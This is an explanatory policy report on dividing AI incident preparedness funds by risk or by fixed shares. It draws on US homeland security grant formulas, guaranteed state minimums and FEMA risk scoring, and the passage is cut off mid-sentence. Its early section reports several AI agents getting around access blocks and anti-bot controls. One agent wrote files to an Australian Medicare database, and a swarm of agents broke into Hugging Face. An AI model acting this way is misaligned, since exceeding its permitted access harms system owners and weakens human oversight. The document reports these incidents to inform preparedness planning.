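# Allocating Public Funds for AI Incident Preparedness by Risk Rather Than by Fixed Shares

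## Preparedness grants and what an AI incident fund would pay for

A preparedness grant is money that a central government gives to states, cities or other bodies to build capacity before an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. Congress set up a program in 1996 that helped more than 150 cities with biological, chemical and nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress spent far more, created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and put it in charge of the grants. In fiscal year 2025, DHS administered 12 preparedness programs with a total budget of about $1.7 billion.

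Governments with a fixed sum for AI incident preparedness must now decide whether to guarantee every region a share or send the money where the risk is greatest. These grant programs have faced the same question from the start. Guaranteed shares give every region some money, and nobody has to predict where the next emergency will occur. Risk-based shares put more money where officials expect more harm, but they are only as good as the risk estimates used to set them. The United States has never chosen between these methods and uses both, so anyone designing an AI fund can learn from two decades of experience with its grants.

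### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's use, misuse or failure causes harm or nearly does. In one such incident in June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, was researching healthcare spending as part of an internal evaluation. It got around the blocks on a statistics database belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Egypt Independent's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had opened non-public files and written its own files to the database. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

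In a second case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had created a swarm of agents during cybersecurity testing, and that the agents had then broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

Transluce, an AI research lab, described three failed attempts by other agents, all during ordinary web searches. In May, agents flooded a University of New Mexico collection with requests for a photograph, and later that month others targeted the website Data USA for figures on the University of Iowa. In June, an agent looking for statistics got past the anti-bot controls of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare but exposed no non-public data. In each case, Egypt Independent reports, the agents turned to "cyber exploits" after failing to get an answer by normal means.

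Some definitions of an AI incident would exclude those failures. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm. Such harm includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of the laws protecting them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public repository run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, also includes near harms. Under the OECD definitions, the three failed attempts are hazards, and the Medicare breach is hard to classify because Marles said that the system had "not been in any way compromised".

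The wider meaning of "incident", which includes failed attempts, is more useful for a preparedness fund. A government can learn from failed attempts how agents try to gain access, before anyone is harmed. But including them makes the count noisier. OpenAI told reporters that it was prioritizing the most serious cases over activity such as agents "spamming websites", and a fund that gave every near miss the same weight would lose that distinction.

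### Monitoring, response and resilience

Money can help with such events by paying for monitoring, which detects incidents; response, the people and plans that contain them; and resilience, the systems that keep working during them.

The Australian case shows why monitoring and response need separate budgets. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) puts the delay before OpenAI disclosed the breach at nearly three months, but it had more than one cause. By OpenAI's account, the company learned of the June breach only in August, when it reviewed its models' activity. It notified the Australian government on September 10 through a public mailbox, and by Albanese's account the responsible minister did not hear of it for another five days. Better monitoring, by the company or by the agency that ran the portal, might have closed the gap between June and August, but it would not have moved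 the message from the mailbox to the minister any faster. The five-day delay was a failure of response, and a cheap remedy is a staffed contact point that AI companies know about in advance.

An AI incident fund would mostly pay for things that existing grants already cover. The funding notice for the main US program, DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026), lets states pay the salaries of intelligence analysts, who must either complete training within six months or have two years' experience. An AI fund could similarly pay an analyst to read the access logs of state websites and look for agents trying to get around a block. For response, the notice covers the cost of designing, running and evaluating an exercise. A state health department could spend a day practising how to cut off an agent, preserve the evidence and reach the right minister or governor. For resilience,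 the notice also covers generators, batteries, cybersecurity equipment and plans for continuing operations when normal systems fail.

Two ordinary cyberattacks, neither with any reported link to AI, show how resilience helps small cities. *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack* (Topping, 2026) describes how a Kansas city had to shut its City Hall and core network. Its public safety systems stayed online because they and the city's industrial controls were isolated from the rest. Suisun City, a California community of about 30,000 people, fared worse, declaring an emergency in August 2026 after malware hit its 911 systems, according to TechSpot's *A California city just declared an emergency* (2026). The isolation that helped Fort Scott would work the same way if the intruder were an AI agent.

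Resilience spending helps in many kinds of emergency, which is a strength but also a complication for an AI incident fund. A generator works whatever caused the outage, so a fund that bought mainly generators would in effect be a general emergency fund. Monitoring is more specific to AI, since an analyst who knows how AI agents behave is of little use in a flood. The Congressional Research Service lists the choice between all-hazards and threat-specific assistance among the questions Congress still faces over its existing grants.

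The three kinds of spending also differ in how closely they are tied to a place. One team of analysts can watch the logs of many agencies from a single office, while an isolated 911 network protects only the town that has it. Some monitoring is not tied to any region. Transluce found its cases from outside government. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised an Australian task force to ward off further attacks. A government that spends mostly on monitoring may therefore have little left to divide by region.

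The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* assesses whether the government is ready for AI-driven risks in general. It covers companies' reporting obligations, escalation procedures, information sharing between agencies and the government's cyber security posture. Only some of these areas need grant funding. A duty to report breaches promptly costs the government little, and in the Medicare case it might have gained more time than any equipment.

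An AI fund could not simply copy the US rules on what recipients may buy. Every project under the DHS notice must have a connection to terrorism. Equipment for other disasters qualifies only if it also has that connection, so an accident like the one at Medicare would not by itself justify a purchase. The notice also excludes recovery after an incident, and it caps personnel costs at half of an award unless the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that runs these grants, waives the limit. That cap would constrain an AI program, because the costs of monitoring and response are largely salaries.

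### How a US preparedness grant travels

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 authorizes the preparedness grants and sets their basic rules, and Congress funds them each year through an appropriations act. FEMA then calculates how much each recipient can expect and publishes the amounts in a notice, but the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the final decision on awards.

Two grants account for most of the money. The State Homeland Security Program (SHSP) has $394.25 million for fiscal year 2026 and goes to all 56 states and territories, including the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The Urban Area Security Initiative (UASI) has $584.25 million and goes only to cities that DHS judges to be at high risk of terrorism. The notice divides the UASI money among 44 urban areas, from $2.7 million for Milwaukee to $142.5 million for New York. A smaller grant for border security brings the total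 to $1.064 billion. DHS reports having invested more than $65 billion in the nation's preparedness since 2003 through these and similar programs.

Federal grant money reaches a town in several stages, as Kansas, the home of Fort Scott, can illustrate. The 2026 notice lists $4,362,750 for Kansas under SHSP, the minimum the law guarantees a state. Because Kansas could see that figure before it applied, it uses its application to explain how it will spend the money, not to compete with other states for more.

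Only the State Administrative Agency in each state may apply to FEMA for a grant. Fort Scott and tribal governments must submit their projects to that agency, which assembles a single application of two to twelve "investments" and explains the capability gap each would fill. States also assess their own threats and shortfalls for FEMA. These assessments guide what a state buys but do not affect how much it gets, even when they reveal a serious weakness.

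Once the award is final, the state agency must pass at least 80% of it to local or tribal governments within 45 days. For Kansas that comes to $3,490,200, and the state may keep up to $872,550 for its own needs. UASI money also goes to the state agency first, even when the risk that justified it lies in one city. The 45 days begin only after FEMA lifts any remaining holds on the funds, and FEMA reviews each payment request before paying it.

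FEMA accepted applications for 2026 from June 24 to July 24 and had until September 30 to make its awards, and recipients have until August 31, 2029 to finish their projects. The Medicare affair went from breach to public disclosure within a single summer, so a fund on the American model could not have paid for anything while it was going on. Such a fund pays for capacity to handle later emergencies, so whoever divides the money has to judge where AI systems will cause trouble some years ahead.

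### Fixed shares and risk-based shares

A risk model is a formula that weights each item of data about a place to produce a risk score, a number for ranking recipients. It is therefore slightly misleading to describe the dispute over these grants as a choice between a formula and a risk assessment, as people often do. The Congressional Research Service uses similar labels in its table of programs: SHSP has an "allocation formula mandated by Congress", while DHS determines the UASI cities and amounts through a risk assessment of the 100 largest metropolitan areas.

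*Homeland Security Grant Program* (2018), a Government Accountability Office audit, found that a state's SHSP award depended on both a fixed minimum set by law and FEMA's risk model. In 2012 each state was guaranteed about $2.74 million, and its risk score determined what it received beyond that. For UASI, the audit found that FEMA's model ranked the cities and DHS leaders then decided how to allocate the funding.

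The difference that matters is between shares that a law fixes in advance and shares that move with an estimate of risk. Take an invented fund of $100 million and four regions. Under equal fixed shares each region gets $25 million, this year and every year, until lawmakers change the rule. Under the simplest risk-based rule, a region's award is the whole fund multiplied by that region's part of the total risk score:

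award = fund × (region's score ÷ sum of all scores)

If the four regions score 40, 30, 20 and 10, they receive $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million. Suppose the fourth region's score rises to 60 the next year, perhaps because its hospitals have handed their scheduling to AI agents. The scores now add up to 150, so the fourth region's award rises to $40 million and the first region's falls to about $26.7 million, even though the first region is no safer and nobody has voted on the change. Supporters of risk-based allocation want awards to respond to risk in this way, but such changes can make it harder for a state budget office to keep an analyst on the payroll.

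Population formulas fall between fixed shares and risk-based allocation. They adjust as people move, but they belong with the fixed shares because they contain no estimate of danger. The distinction is not sharp, since FEMA's risk model uses population as one measure of how much damage an attack would do, and also weighs threat and vulnerability. Allocating money by population therefore resembles using a risk score with most of its components missing.

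A law can fix shares by purpose as well as by place. States and cities must spend at least 35% of their SHSP and UASI money on law enforcement work that prevents terrorism, regardless of how they rate their other needs. A legislature could similarly reserve part of an AI fund for monitoring and allocate the rest by risk.

Neither approach accounts for how much harm another dollar would prevent. A risk score measures only how much harm a place might suffer. A third rule would send each dollar wherever it reduces risk the most, which could be a region with a moderate score where no one monitors the logs.

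## Guaranteed minimums for every state

SHSP's guaranteed minimum began as a rule for a much smaller program. Brunet (2005), in *Grant Funding to State and Local Governments and Systematic Assessment of Vulnerability*, traces it to a 1998 Justice Department grant, which gave $12 million to 41 local jurisdictions, chosen by competition, to prepare for chemical, biological and similar attacks. In 1999 the department dropped the competition and divided $51.8 million among all the states by formula. A 0.75% share of that was worth less than $400,000. Congress wrote the 0.75% minimum into the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001. As spending grew after the September 11 attacks, the minimum's value rose to $11.25 million per state by fiscal year 2005.

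### The 0.75% rule

Section 1014 of the act guaranteed each state at least 0.75% of the money appropriated for these grants in a year. American Samoa, Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and the U.S. Virgin Islands had a right to at least 0.25% each. The District of Columbia and Puerto Rico counted as states, which made 52 full shares and four smaller ones:

(52 × 0.75%) + (4 × 0.25%) = 39% + 1% = 40%

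Later accounts differ on the territories' percentage. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Funding in Homeland Security Grant Legislation* (2005) gives it as 0.025% in the text, but the dollar amounts in its tables imply 0.08%. The act itself, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 6*, sets it at 0.25%. *Homeland Security Grant Formulas* (Reese, 2005) reports a payment of $3.75 million per territory for fiscal year 2005, which is consistent with 0.25%.

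The act left the other 60% to the administration. DHS chose to divide it by population, so until fiscal year 2006 no part of a state's SHSP award depended on an estimate of its risk. A state's share of the whole fund was:

share = 0.75% + 0.6 × (state's share of national population)

A state with 12% of the population got 7.95% of the money, about two-thirds of what it would have received under a pure population split. A state with 0.2% of the population got 0.87%, more than four times its population share. The break-even point was 1.875% of the population, or roughly 5.5 million people in 2004. About 30 of the 50 states were smaller than that and gained from the minimum, and together they held a majority in the Senate.

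### Wyoming and New York

Critics of the formula relied most on a comparison between Wyoming and New York. In 2003, the State Homeland Security Program (SHSP) gave Wyoming $35.50 per resident and New York $5.05, according to Government Executive's *Spreading Security* (2005). Stephen Flynn, a former Coast Guard commander who had directed a task force on homeland security, told Time in *How Safe Are We?* that "blowing off New York and L.A." to keep Wyoming safe made no sense.

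Matt Mayer, who then ran the DHS grants office, called the figures "an apples-to-oranges comparison". If both states bought the same radio system, Wyoming would spend many times more per resident because far fewer residents would share the cost. The gap also narrows when grants with no state minimum are included. Across all DHS grant programs in fiscal year 2005, New York received $298.4 million and Wyoming $13.9 million. Stateline's *On the Record* (2005) gives the amounts per resident that year as $15.54 and $27.80, a ratio of less than two to one instead of seven to one. California received less than either, at $8.05 per resident.

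Wyoming's grant was also too small to make much difference to other states. Brunet calculated that giving all of it to California would have raised California's funding by only 45 cents per resident. The 40% that went to the minimums is a better measure of what they cost the larger states. In fiscal year 2005 it came to $600 million, which DHS had to pay out before it could consider how the states differed.

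### The fight over the formula

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission argued that homeland security assistance should not "remain a program for general revenue sharing", meaning federal money that states receive without having to show a particular need. The commission wanted the grants to supplement state and local resources where risks or vulnerabilities justified it, and it put Washington and New York City at the top of the list. It also accepted that "every state and city needs to have some minimum infrastructure for emergency response", so a small guaranteed minimum could have been consistent with its objection to the way DHS divided the fund.

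Lawmakers removed the grant provisions from the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 because they disagreed about how small the state minimums should be. In 2005 the House and Senate each had a bill that covered SHSP, UASI and a related law enforcement grant together. H.R. 1544, which the House passed, would have divided all the money by risk and then topped up any state that received less than 0.25%, or 0.45% if it lay on an international border. S. 21, which a Senate committee approved, would have paid each state 0.55% first and divided the rest by risk. It would also have let states choose a sliding scale, which would have raised California's guarantee to about $81 million and New York's to $48 million.

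The percentages in these bills were misleading, as Reese's state-by-state estimates show, because they applied to different totals. The existing minimum was 0.75% of $1.5 billion, or $11.25 million per state. The Senate's 0.55% would have applied to $2.7 billion, because it included UASI and other discretionary grants. That would have given each state at least $14.85 million, raising the minimum by about a third even though the percentage fell by about a quarter. The House's 0.25% would have cut the minimum to $6.75 million for most states, but states on the border would have had a minimum of $12.15 million, slightly more than before.

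The bills also differed in when they applied the minimum. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes a guaranteed base, as in the Senate bill, from a floor, as in the House bill. With a base, every state gets the guaranteed sum and then a risk-based share of what is left. With a floor, the government first divides the whole fund by risk, then tops up only the states that fall short, taking the money proportionally from the others. If Wyoming's risk-based share under the House plan had been 0.20%, it would have received another 0.05% to reach the 0.25% minimum.

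The invented fund of $100 million, with four regions scoring 40, 30, 20 and 10, makes the difference visible. Suppose that the law guarantees each region $15 million:

| Region's risk score | Risk only | Base of $15 million | Floor of $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $40.0 million | $31.0 million | $37.8 million |
| 30 | $30.0 million | $27.0 million | $28.3 million |
| 20 | $20.0 million | $23.0 million | $18.9 million |
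| 10 | $10.0 million | $19.0 million | $15.0 million |

A base and a floor guarantee each state the same minimum, but the base keeps $60 million out of the risk calculation, while the floor moves only $5 million.

The percentages may partly reflect the smallest states' share of seats in Congress. The St. Louis Fed's *National Economic Trends* (2006) points out that a state with a single representative holds 1/435 of the House, or 0.23%, close to the 0.25% in the House bill. Counting its two senators, the same state holds 3/535 of Congress, or 0.56%, close to the Senate's 0.55%. With only two figures, the match could easily be chance, but a Senate in which most members come from smaller states could be expected to want the higher minimum.

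The two chambers never reconciled their bills, and the 0.75% rule stayed. Congress instead cut SHSP from $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2005 to $550 million in 2006, while the group of discretionary grants that included UASI, none of which had a state minimum, fell only from $1.2 billion to $1.155 billion. State grants to the smallest states fell from about $18 to about $13 per resident. The St. Louis Fed estimated that lowering the minimum to 0.55% without shrinking the program would have had roughly the same effect on those states. DHS also began to distribute the money above the minimums by risk.

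The Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act changed the rule in August 2007. Congress set the minimum at 0.375% for fiscal year 2008 and lowered it to 0.365%, 0.36%, 0.355% and then 0.35%, where it has stayed since 2012. The territories' share became 0.08%. According to Reese and Maguire (2008), in *Distribution of Homeland Security Grants in FY2007 and P.L. 110-53*, DHS would first allocate funds based on risk and on how effective it expected each state's plans to be, and the minimum was to work as a floor. DHS had already used a floor in 2007.

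### What the minimum is worth now

The 2007 law halved the minimum percentage but applied it to a larger base. The old minimum was 0.75% of the state grants. The new one is a percentage of SHSP and UASI funding combined, although it is paid from SHSP alone. In fiscal year 2008 the two programs had about $1.64 billion combined, so the 0.375% minimum was about $6.2 million, or 0.72% of SHSP, only slightly below the old 0.75%. SHSP then shrank faster than UASI, and by 2018 the 0.35% minimum equaled 0.85% of SHSP, a larger share than the PATRIOT Act had guaranteed.

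In fiscal year 2012, 34 states received $2,801,000 each, while New York received $55.6 million, according to the 2018 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). For each of the 34 states, $2,745,000 was the legal minimum, and GAO attributed the other $56,000 to risk. Since all 34 got the same $56,000, that money cannot have reflected any difference in risk among them.

The number of states funded mainly at the minimum rose from 19 in 2008 to 35 in 2013, fell to 25 in 2015, and reached 37 in 2018. GAO also estimated how much of SHSP was allocated by the risk model by subtracting every state's and territory's minimum from the total. The estimate was 63% in 2009, 51% in 2012 and 55% in 2018. If the minimum works as a floor, this method understates the role of risk, because New York, for example, would have received its first $2.7 million based on its risk score anyway.

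The 2026 minimums are higher than the rule as written requires. SHSP and UASI together have $978.5 million, so a state's 0.35% share is about $3.42 million. Fifty-two of these shares and four territorial shares of 0.08% total about $181 million, or 46% of SHSP. But the allocation table in DHS's notice gives every state at least $4,362,750, the amount listed for Kansas, and every territory $997,200. At those rates, the 56 minimums total $230.9 million, or 59% of SHSP.

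Both amounts exactly equal the percentages set by law, applied to $1,246.5 million, which is $268 million more than the two programs' listed budgets. DHS does not explain the difference in the notice. The law refers to funds "appropriated" under the two sections, so DHS may be counting money it distributes in other ways.

In the table, 36 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico are each due exactly $4,362,750, which appears to be a guaranteed minimum. They and the four territories receive 43% of SHSP funds. The remaining 14 states share the rest, with amounts ranging from $4.65 million for Arizona to $59.2 million for New York. Michigan gets the same amount as Vermont, although it had 16 times as many people in 2004.

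Small changes in estimated risk do not change the awards of the 38 recipients at the state minimum. The risk in a state well below the cutoff could double without increasing its award. That would be a serious weakness in an AI fund if officials expected the danger to shift quickly between places.

### The case for minimums, tested

Few people in this debate denied that every state needs some basic capacity. Preparedness has fixed costs, such as the radio system in Mayer's example. States with few people may also have ports, power plants and farms that the rest of the country depends on.

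Fixed costs justify a fixed sum, however, and the US minimum is a percentage. It was worth about $6.2 million in 2008, $2.7 million in 2012 and $4.4 million in 2026, but the price of radio networks did not fall by more than half between 2008 and 2012. The need for equipment should also decline once states have bought it. Marc Short, a DHS spokesman, used that reasoning in 2005 to defend the move toward risk-based funding, saying the department had by then made a significant investment in every state. Salaries and maintenance recur each year, but a legislature could estimate those costs and pay them directly.

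The grants were also probably never large enough to create a basic capacity. Maguire and Reese (2007), in *Department of Homeland Security Grants to State and Local Governments*, compared grants from seven DHS programs with state and local spending on public safety. The grants averaged 1.39% of that spending and were below 3% in 46 states, so states paid for nearly all of their capacity themselves. The figure was 5.6% in North Dakota, so losing a grant could affect a small state more than the average suggests. Tim Ransdell, who studied the grants for the Public Policy Institute of California, told Time that the total was too small to bring every town up to a basic level of readiness.

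Critics also said that minimums produced waste. Veronique de Rugy, an economist at the think tank American Enterprise Institute, gave Government Executive two examples. Washington state had bought a $63,000 decontamination unit although it had no hazardous materials team, and Martha's Vineyard, a holiday island in Massachusetts, had received $900,000 for port security. Neither example is strong evidence against minimums. Washington had more than six million people, so it was one of the states that lost money because of the minimum, and port security had its own grants with no state minimum. Poor purchases are a reason to check what recipients buy, whichever formula is used.

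Bruce Cheney, New Hampshire's director of emergency management, gave Time a different defense of guaranteed minimums. He said New York had added so much security that a terrorist might decide to attack Portsmouth, New Hampshire, instead. Economists call this target shifting. On this view, a government that protects only the most likely targets makes the weakest places more attractive to attackers.

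How strongly this supports minimums depends on how much damage an attacker could do in each place. Suppose an attack on a large city has a 20% chance of success and would cause $1 billion in damage, while an attack on a small town has an 80% chance and would cause $100 million. The expected damage is $200 million in the city and $80 million in the town. An attacker who wants to do the most harm will choose the city until its defenses push the chance of success below 8%. Even then, the next choice may be another large city. After the London bombings of July 2005, the Los Angeles Times' *Weighing the risk* argued that terrorists had no interest in ranch towns. One attack is weak evidence for that, but the calculation above also suggests that attackers would prefer large cities.

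Attackers do not always choose targets this way. DHS officials told GAO that it was hard to predict where a lone attacker would strike, so they gave every urban area a minimum threat score. This accounts for the risk from lone attackers within the risk model, adding to each area's score without guaranteeing any area a share of the money.

The argument for protecting the weakest place is much stronger when a breach in one place gives access to others. In air travel, a bag that one airline fails to screen can end up on another airline's plane. Similarly, an intruder, whether a person or an AI agent, might reach a state computer system through a town's poorly protected connection. This is a good reason to pay for securing such connections, but a weaker reason to pay every state the same amount, because the number of connections has little to do with the number of states.

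Supporters of minimums can also point to the poor quality of risk estimates. If the scores were pure noise, equal shares would be the better choice. Brunet (2006) illustrates the uncertainty in *Vulnerabilities to Terrorism*, which sorts possible targets into those spread evenly across the states, those that follow population, and those that do neither. The PATRIOT Act minimum roughly covers the first group, and the population share covers the second. Neither covers the third, which includes oil and gas pipelines, chemical plants and livestock facilities. When Brunet compared the formula with an allocation based entirely on risk, California was the most over-funded state, the opposite of what critics had been saying.

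This was a preliminary draft, and its result depends on a questionable assumption. Brunet took Indiana's weights for different kinds of target and applied them nationwide, assuming that targets of the same kind were equally likely to be attacked successfully, and would cause equal losses, wherever they were. Yankee Stadium therefore counted as no riskier than a university stadium in Kansas. Anyone who thinks that terrorists prefer New York will reject the ranking. But if one assumption can so strongly affect whether California seems to get too much or too little, there is reason to be cautious about dividing a whole fund by score.

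Equal shares also imply a judgment about need, and a crude one. Risk scores are more reliable at the top than near the cutoff. GAO found that New York, Los Angeles and Chicago received the largest UASI awards year after year, whereas a small change in one measure could decide which of two cities near the cutoff qualified. State scores likewise differ widely at the top and very little at the bottom. A floor does little harm among low-scoring states, where it replaces small, unreliable differences with equal amounts. A base also takes money from the states whose high scores are the least in doubt, so uncertainty is a better argument for a floor than for a base.

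Neighboring jurisdictions help each other in emergencies, an arrangement called mutual aid, so each state has some interest in how well its neighbors are prepared. Congress took this into account in 2007 when it required FEMA to consider whether a state was likely to have to respond to a nearby attack. In 2018 FEMA added a measure of isolation for places such as Hawaii and Guam, which might wait days for outside help. Equal minimums reflect neither factor. Connecticut borders New York and could expect to send crews there, yet in 2026 it is due the same $4,362,750 as Wyoming.

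The remaining argument for guaranteed minimums is political. Jack Riley of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, told Government Executive that "nobody wants to be in the position of not having given money" to a place that terrorists later strike. A program that pays every state also has supporters in every congressional delegation, while a program for a few large cities might struggle to get enough votes. Congress evidently still favors guaranteed minimums, since it included a 1% state minimum in its 2021 cybersecurity grants.

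Guaranteeing every state a minimum did not protect the budget of the State Homeland Security Program (SHSP). Its funding fell from just over $2 billion in fiscal year 2003 to $528 million in 2006, while funding for the Urban Area Security Initiative (UASI), which had no minimum, grew by 19%. Between 2008 and 2018, SHSP lost 53% of its funding and UASI lost 26%. These figures don't show how many votes the minimum won, because Congress funds the two programs together and UASI might have had less support if SHSP had not paid every state.

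## How a risk score is built and how well it holds up

A state's SHSP award above the guaranteed minimum depends largely on its risk score, and a city needs a high enough score to receive any UASI money. Dividing money this way makes sense only if the scores track danger more closely than population or an equal split would.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

*Estimating Terrorism Risk*, which RAND published in 2005, breaks risk into three measurable parts. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a set period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack does damage. Consequence is the average damage from an attack that succeeds. Multiplied together, they give the loss to expect over the period:

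risk = P(attack) × P(damage, given an attack) × average damage, given that the attack succeeds

Suppose a state pays benefits through a website, and there is a 20% chance that an AI agent will try to break in this year. An attempt has a 10% chance of doing damage, which would cost $5 million on average. The risk is 0.20 × 0.10 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year. If the state halves the chance of damage by isolating its payment records, the risk falls to $50,000. Because the result is in dollars, officials can compare it with the risk from a flood or a fire.

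Each such figure covers one kind of damage from one kind of attack on one target. A total for a city requires many of these calculations, and adding them up is valid only if the risks are independent. RAND gives the example of a nuclear attack, which would change the risk to every other target within reach of the blast.

Threat is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on the aims and abilities of groups that governments may know very little about. Engineers can study vulnerability with methods they already use for spacecraft and nuclear reactors. They can also model consequences, although these may depend on luck. For example, a chemical spray at a crowded beach would do much less harm on a hot, dry day with the wind blowing out to sea than on a humid day with the wind blowing across the sand.

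Someone also has to decide which losses matter most. An attack on a refinery district might cost as much as an attack on a business district but kill fewer people. Whether the two places are equally at risk depends on how much weight deaths receive, which data cannot determine.

### What FEMA calculates instead

FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2023 SHSP/UASI Risk Methodology Updates* explains that the agency treats a whole state or metropolitan area as a single asset, with one value each for threat, vulnerability and consequence. Analysts build these values from indicators such as population density and border crossings, then multiply the three and rescale the results so that the riskiest place scores 100. The scores show relative risk and do not estimate expected losses.

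A large city with values of 90, 80 and 100 would have a product of 720,000, and a smaller one with 60, 70 and 20 would have 84,000. The large city's score is set to 100, which gives the smaller one 11.7. That score is a percentage of the large city's product, not a probability or a number of deaths or dollars. If the threat to the large city rises from 90 to 99, the smaller city's score falls to 10.6 although nothing there has changed. If risk doubles everywhere, every score stays the same. Congress therefore cannot use the scores to judge whether the grants have made the country safer.

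FEMA gives threat a weight of 25%, vulnerability 25% and consequence 50%. Such weights are easy to interpret when components are added, but the 2022 formula multiplied them, so doubling any one component doubled the score. FEMA gave the weights some effect by using different ranges: 50 to 100 for threat and vulnerability, and 0 to 100 for consequence. A change in threat or vulnerability alone could therefore at most double a score, while a change in consequence could move it from zero to the maximum.

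In 2023 FEMA replaced those limits with "baseline" amounts that every place receives, equal to 40% of the vulnerability score and 1% of the consequence score. If the underlying data run from 0 to 100, the highest vulnerability score can be 2.5 times the lowest, while the highest consequence score can be 100 times the lowest. Differences in consequence can therefore affect the ranking far more than a 50% weight suggests.

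### How the formula changed

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007), the formula used by the Justice Department and then DHS equated risk with population in fiscal years 2001 to 2003. For 2004 and 2005, DHS scored cities by adding together threat, critical infrastructure and population density, but still distributed state grants by population. RAND reported that the 2004 city formula gave population a weight of 50%, infrastructure 33% and threat 17%.

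Adding the indicators meant that a populous city would get a high risk score even if nobody wanted to attack it. In 2006 DHS switched to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, so that a place with no threat would get a risk score of zero.

DHS made one serious attempt to measure vulnerability that year. Its experts studied a sample of sites of each type and rated each pairing of attack and site type on ten criteria. DHS admitted that comparing all kinds of infrastructure consistently would take much more time and money. For 2007 it stopped measuring vulnerability and gave every state and city a score of 1.0, so threat and consequence alone determined the ranking.

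DHS reasoned that most places are equally vulnerable because people can move freely within the country. But targets that are equally easy to reach can differ in how easy they are to damage. A car bomber can drive up to a hotel or a fortified military base, but RAND points out that the attack is more likely to succeed at the hotel.

GAO's *Homeland Security* (June 2008) recommended that DHS measure how vulnerability varied between places. FEMA agreed but kept vulnerability at 1.0 for 2009. According to GAO's *Homeland Security Grant Program Risk-Based Distribution Methods* (December 2008), FEMA officials said there was little time between grant rounds and that DHS leaders wanted to limit changes from year to year. By then DHS had carried out more than 2,600 vulnerability assessments of critical infrastructure but had not used them in the model. FEMA introduced a vulnerability index for fiscal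 year 2011.

The threat scores were weak for a different reason. Intelligence experts sorted places into tiers after reviewing plots, investigations and reports from detainees. Until 2007 they looked only at the preceding year, then went back to September 2001 in later reviews. States could submit information, but it counted only if it concerned international terrorism. DHS officials told GAO that they had limited confidence in the formula's ability to represent threat, so they gave threat a weight of only 20%.

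Even a count of buildings can be unreliable. In 2006 the DHS inspector general reviewed the National Asset Database, the department's inventory of sites that might need protection. It had about 77,000 entries, including a petting zoo, a flea market and a popcorn business. Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than any other state and about 50% more than New York. States had supplied many of the entries and interpreted DHS's requests differently.

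Since DHS counts infrastructure when it scores risk, a padded list could change how much money states receive. For 2007, the risk model used a much shorter list of about 2,100 assets. States still nominated sites, but DHS set the criteria with other federal agencies and industry, and federal reviewers chose the final list. A site could reach the top tier only if its loss would cause at least two of four disasters, such as more than 5,000 immediate deaths or $75 billion in economic damage within a year. Each top-tier site counted three times as much as any other site. An AI fund that scored states by the number of AI systems they reported using would need similar checks, because states would have a reason to report as many as possible.

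### The weights in 2018 and 2023

The table shows each component's stated share of the total score in three years.

| | 2007 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Vulnerability | 1.0 for every place | 25% | 25% |
| Consequence | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Population, within consequence | 40% | 30% | about 30% |
| Cybersecurity, within threat | none | none | 2.5% |

Population alone counted for more in 2018 than either threat or vulnerability. The threat weight had risen to 30% in 2011, and DHS leaders cut it to 25% for 2018. Officials told GAO this was a policy decision, made partly because lone attackers were so hard to predict. FEMA also capped the effect of population density, which had favored cities full of high-rises because earlier versions of the model assumed attacks like those of September 11. It added visitor numbers and major events such as the Super Bowl to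 the vulnerability score.

The 2023 formula had 18 data elements in addition to the baselines:

| Component | Elements and their weights within the component |
|---|---|
| Threat | Terrorism 80%, transnational organized crime 10%, cybersecurity 10% |
| Vulnerability | Targeted infrastructure 25%, special events 15%, border crossings 12%, daily visitors 10%, visitors relative to residents 10%, isolation 6%, international borders 6%, international waters 6%, economic concentration 5%, community resilience 5% |
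| Consequence | Population density 40%, gross domestic product 25%, total population 20%, national infrastructure 10%, military personnel 5% |

Cybersecurity makes up a tenth of the threat component, or 2.5% of the whole score. Yet FEMA writes in the same document that the cyber threat has "grown exponentially" and dominates its efforts to protect critical infrastructure. The mismatch is partly due to the law, which requires FEMA to weigh threat, vulnerability and consequences "from acts of terrorism". A government that used these scores to divide an AI fund would mostly be allocating money by population and terrorism risk.

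RAND defines vulnerability as the probability that an attack will succeed, and several of FEMA's vulnerability elements do not fit that definition. A coastline or a crowd of tourists, for example, may instead make a place more attractive to an attacker. FEMA also counts daily visitors three times, once in total population under consequence and twice under vulnerability. This raises the scores of tourist cities such as Orlando, and multiplying the components compounds the effect.

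FEMA planned to review the method again for fiscal year 2024 and beyond, so the weights behind the 2026 awards may differ from these. FEMA (2026) described the latest round of grants as aligned with "identified risk and core national security priorities", which could include considerations outside the formula.

### What the reviewers found

GAO's June 2008 audit called DHS's method "reasonable". The auditors had checked whether the model covered all three parts of risk, whether its data came from reliable sources, and whether small changes in the weights altered the results. To test the last point, they raised and lowered the weight of each index until one city displaced another at the cutoff for UASI eligibility. These were the smallest changes that had this effect:

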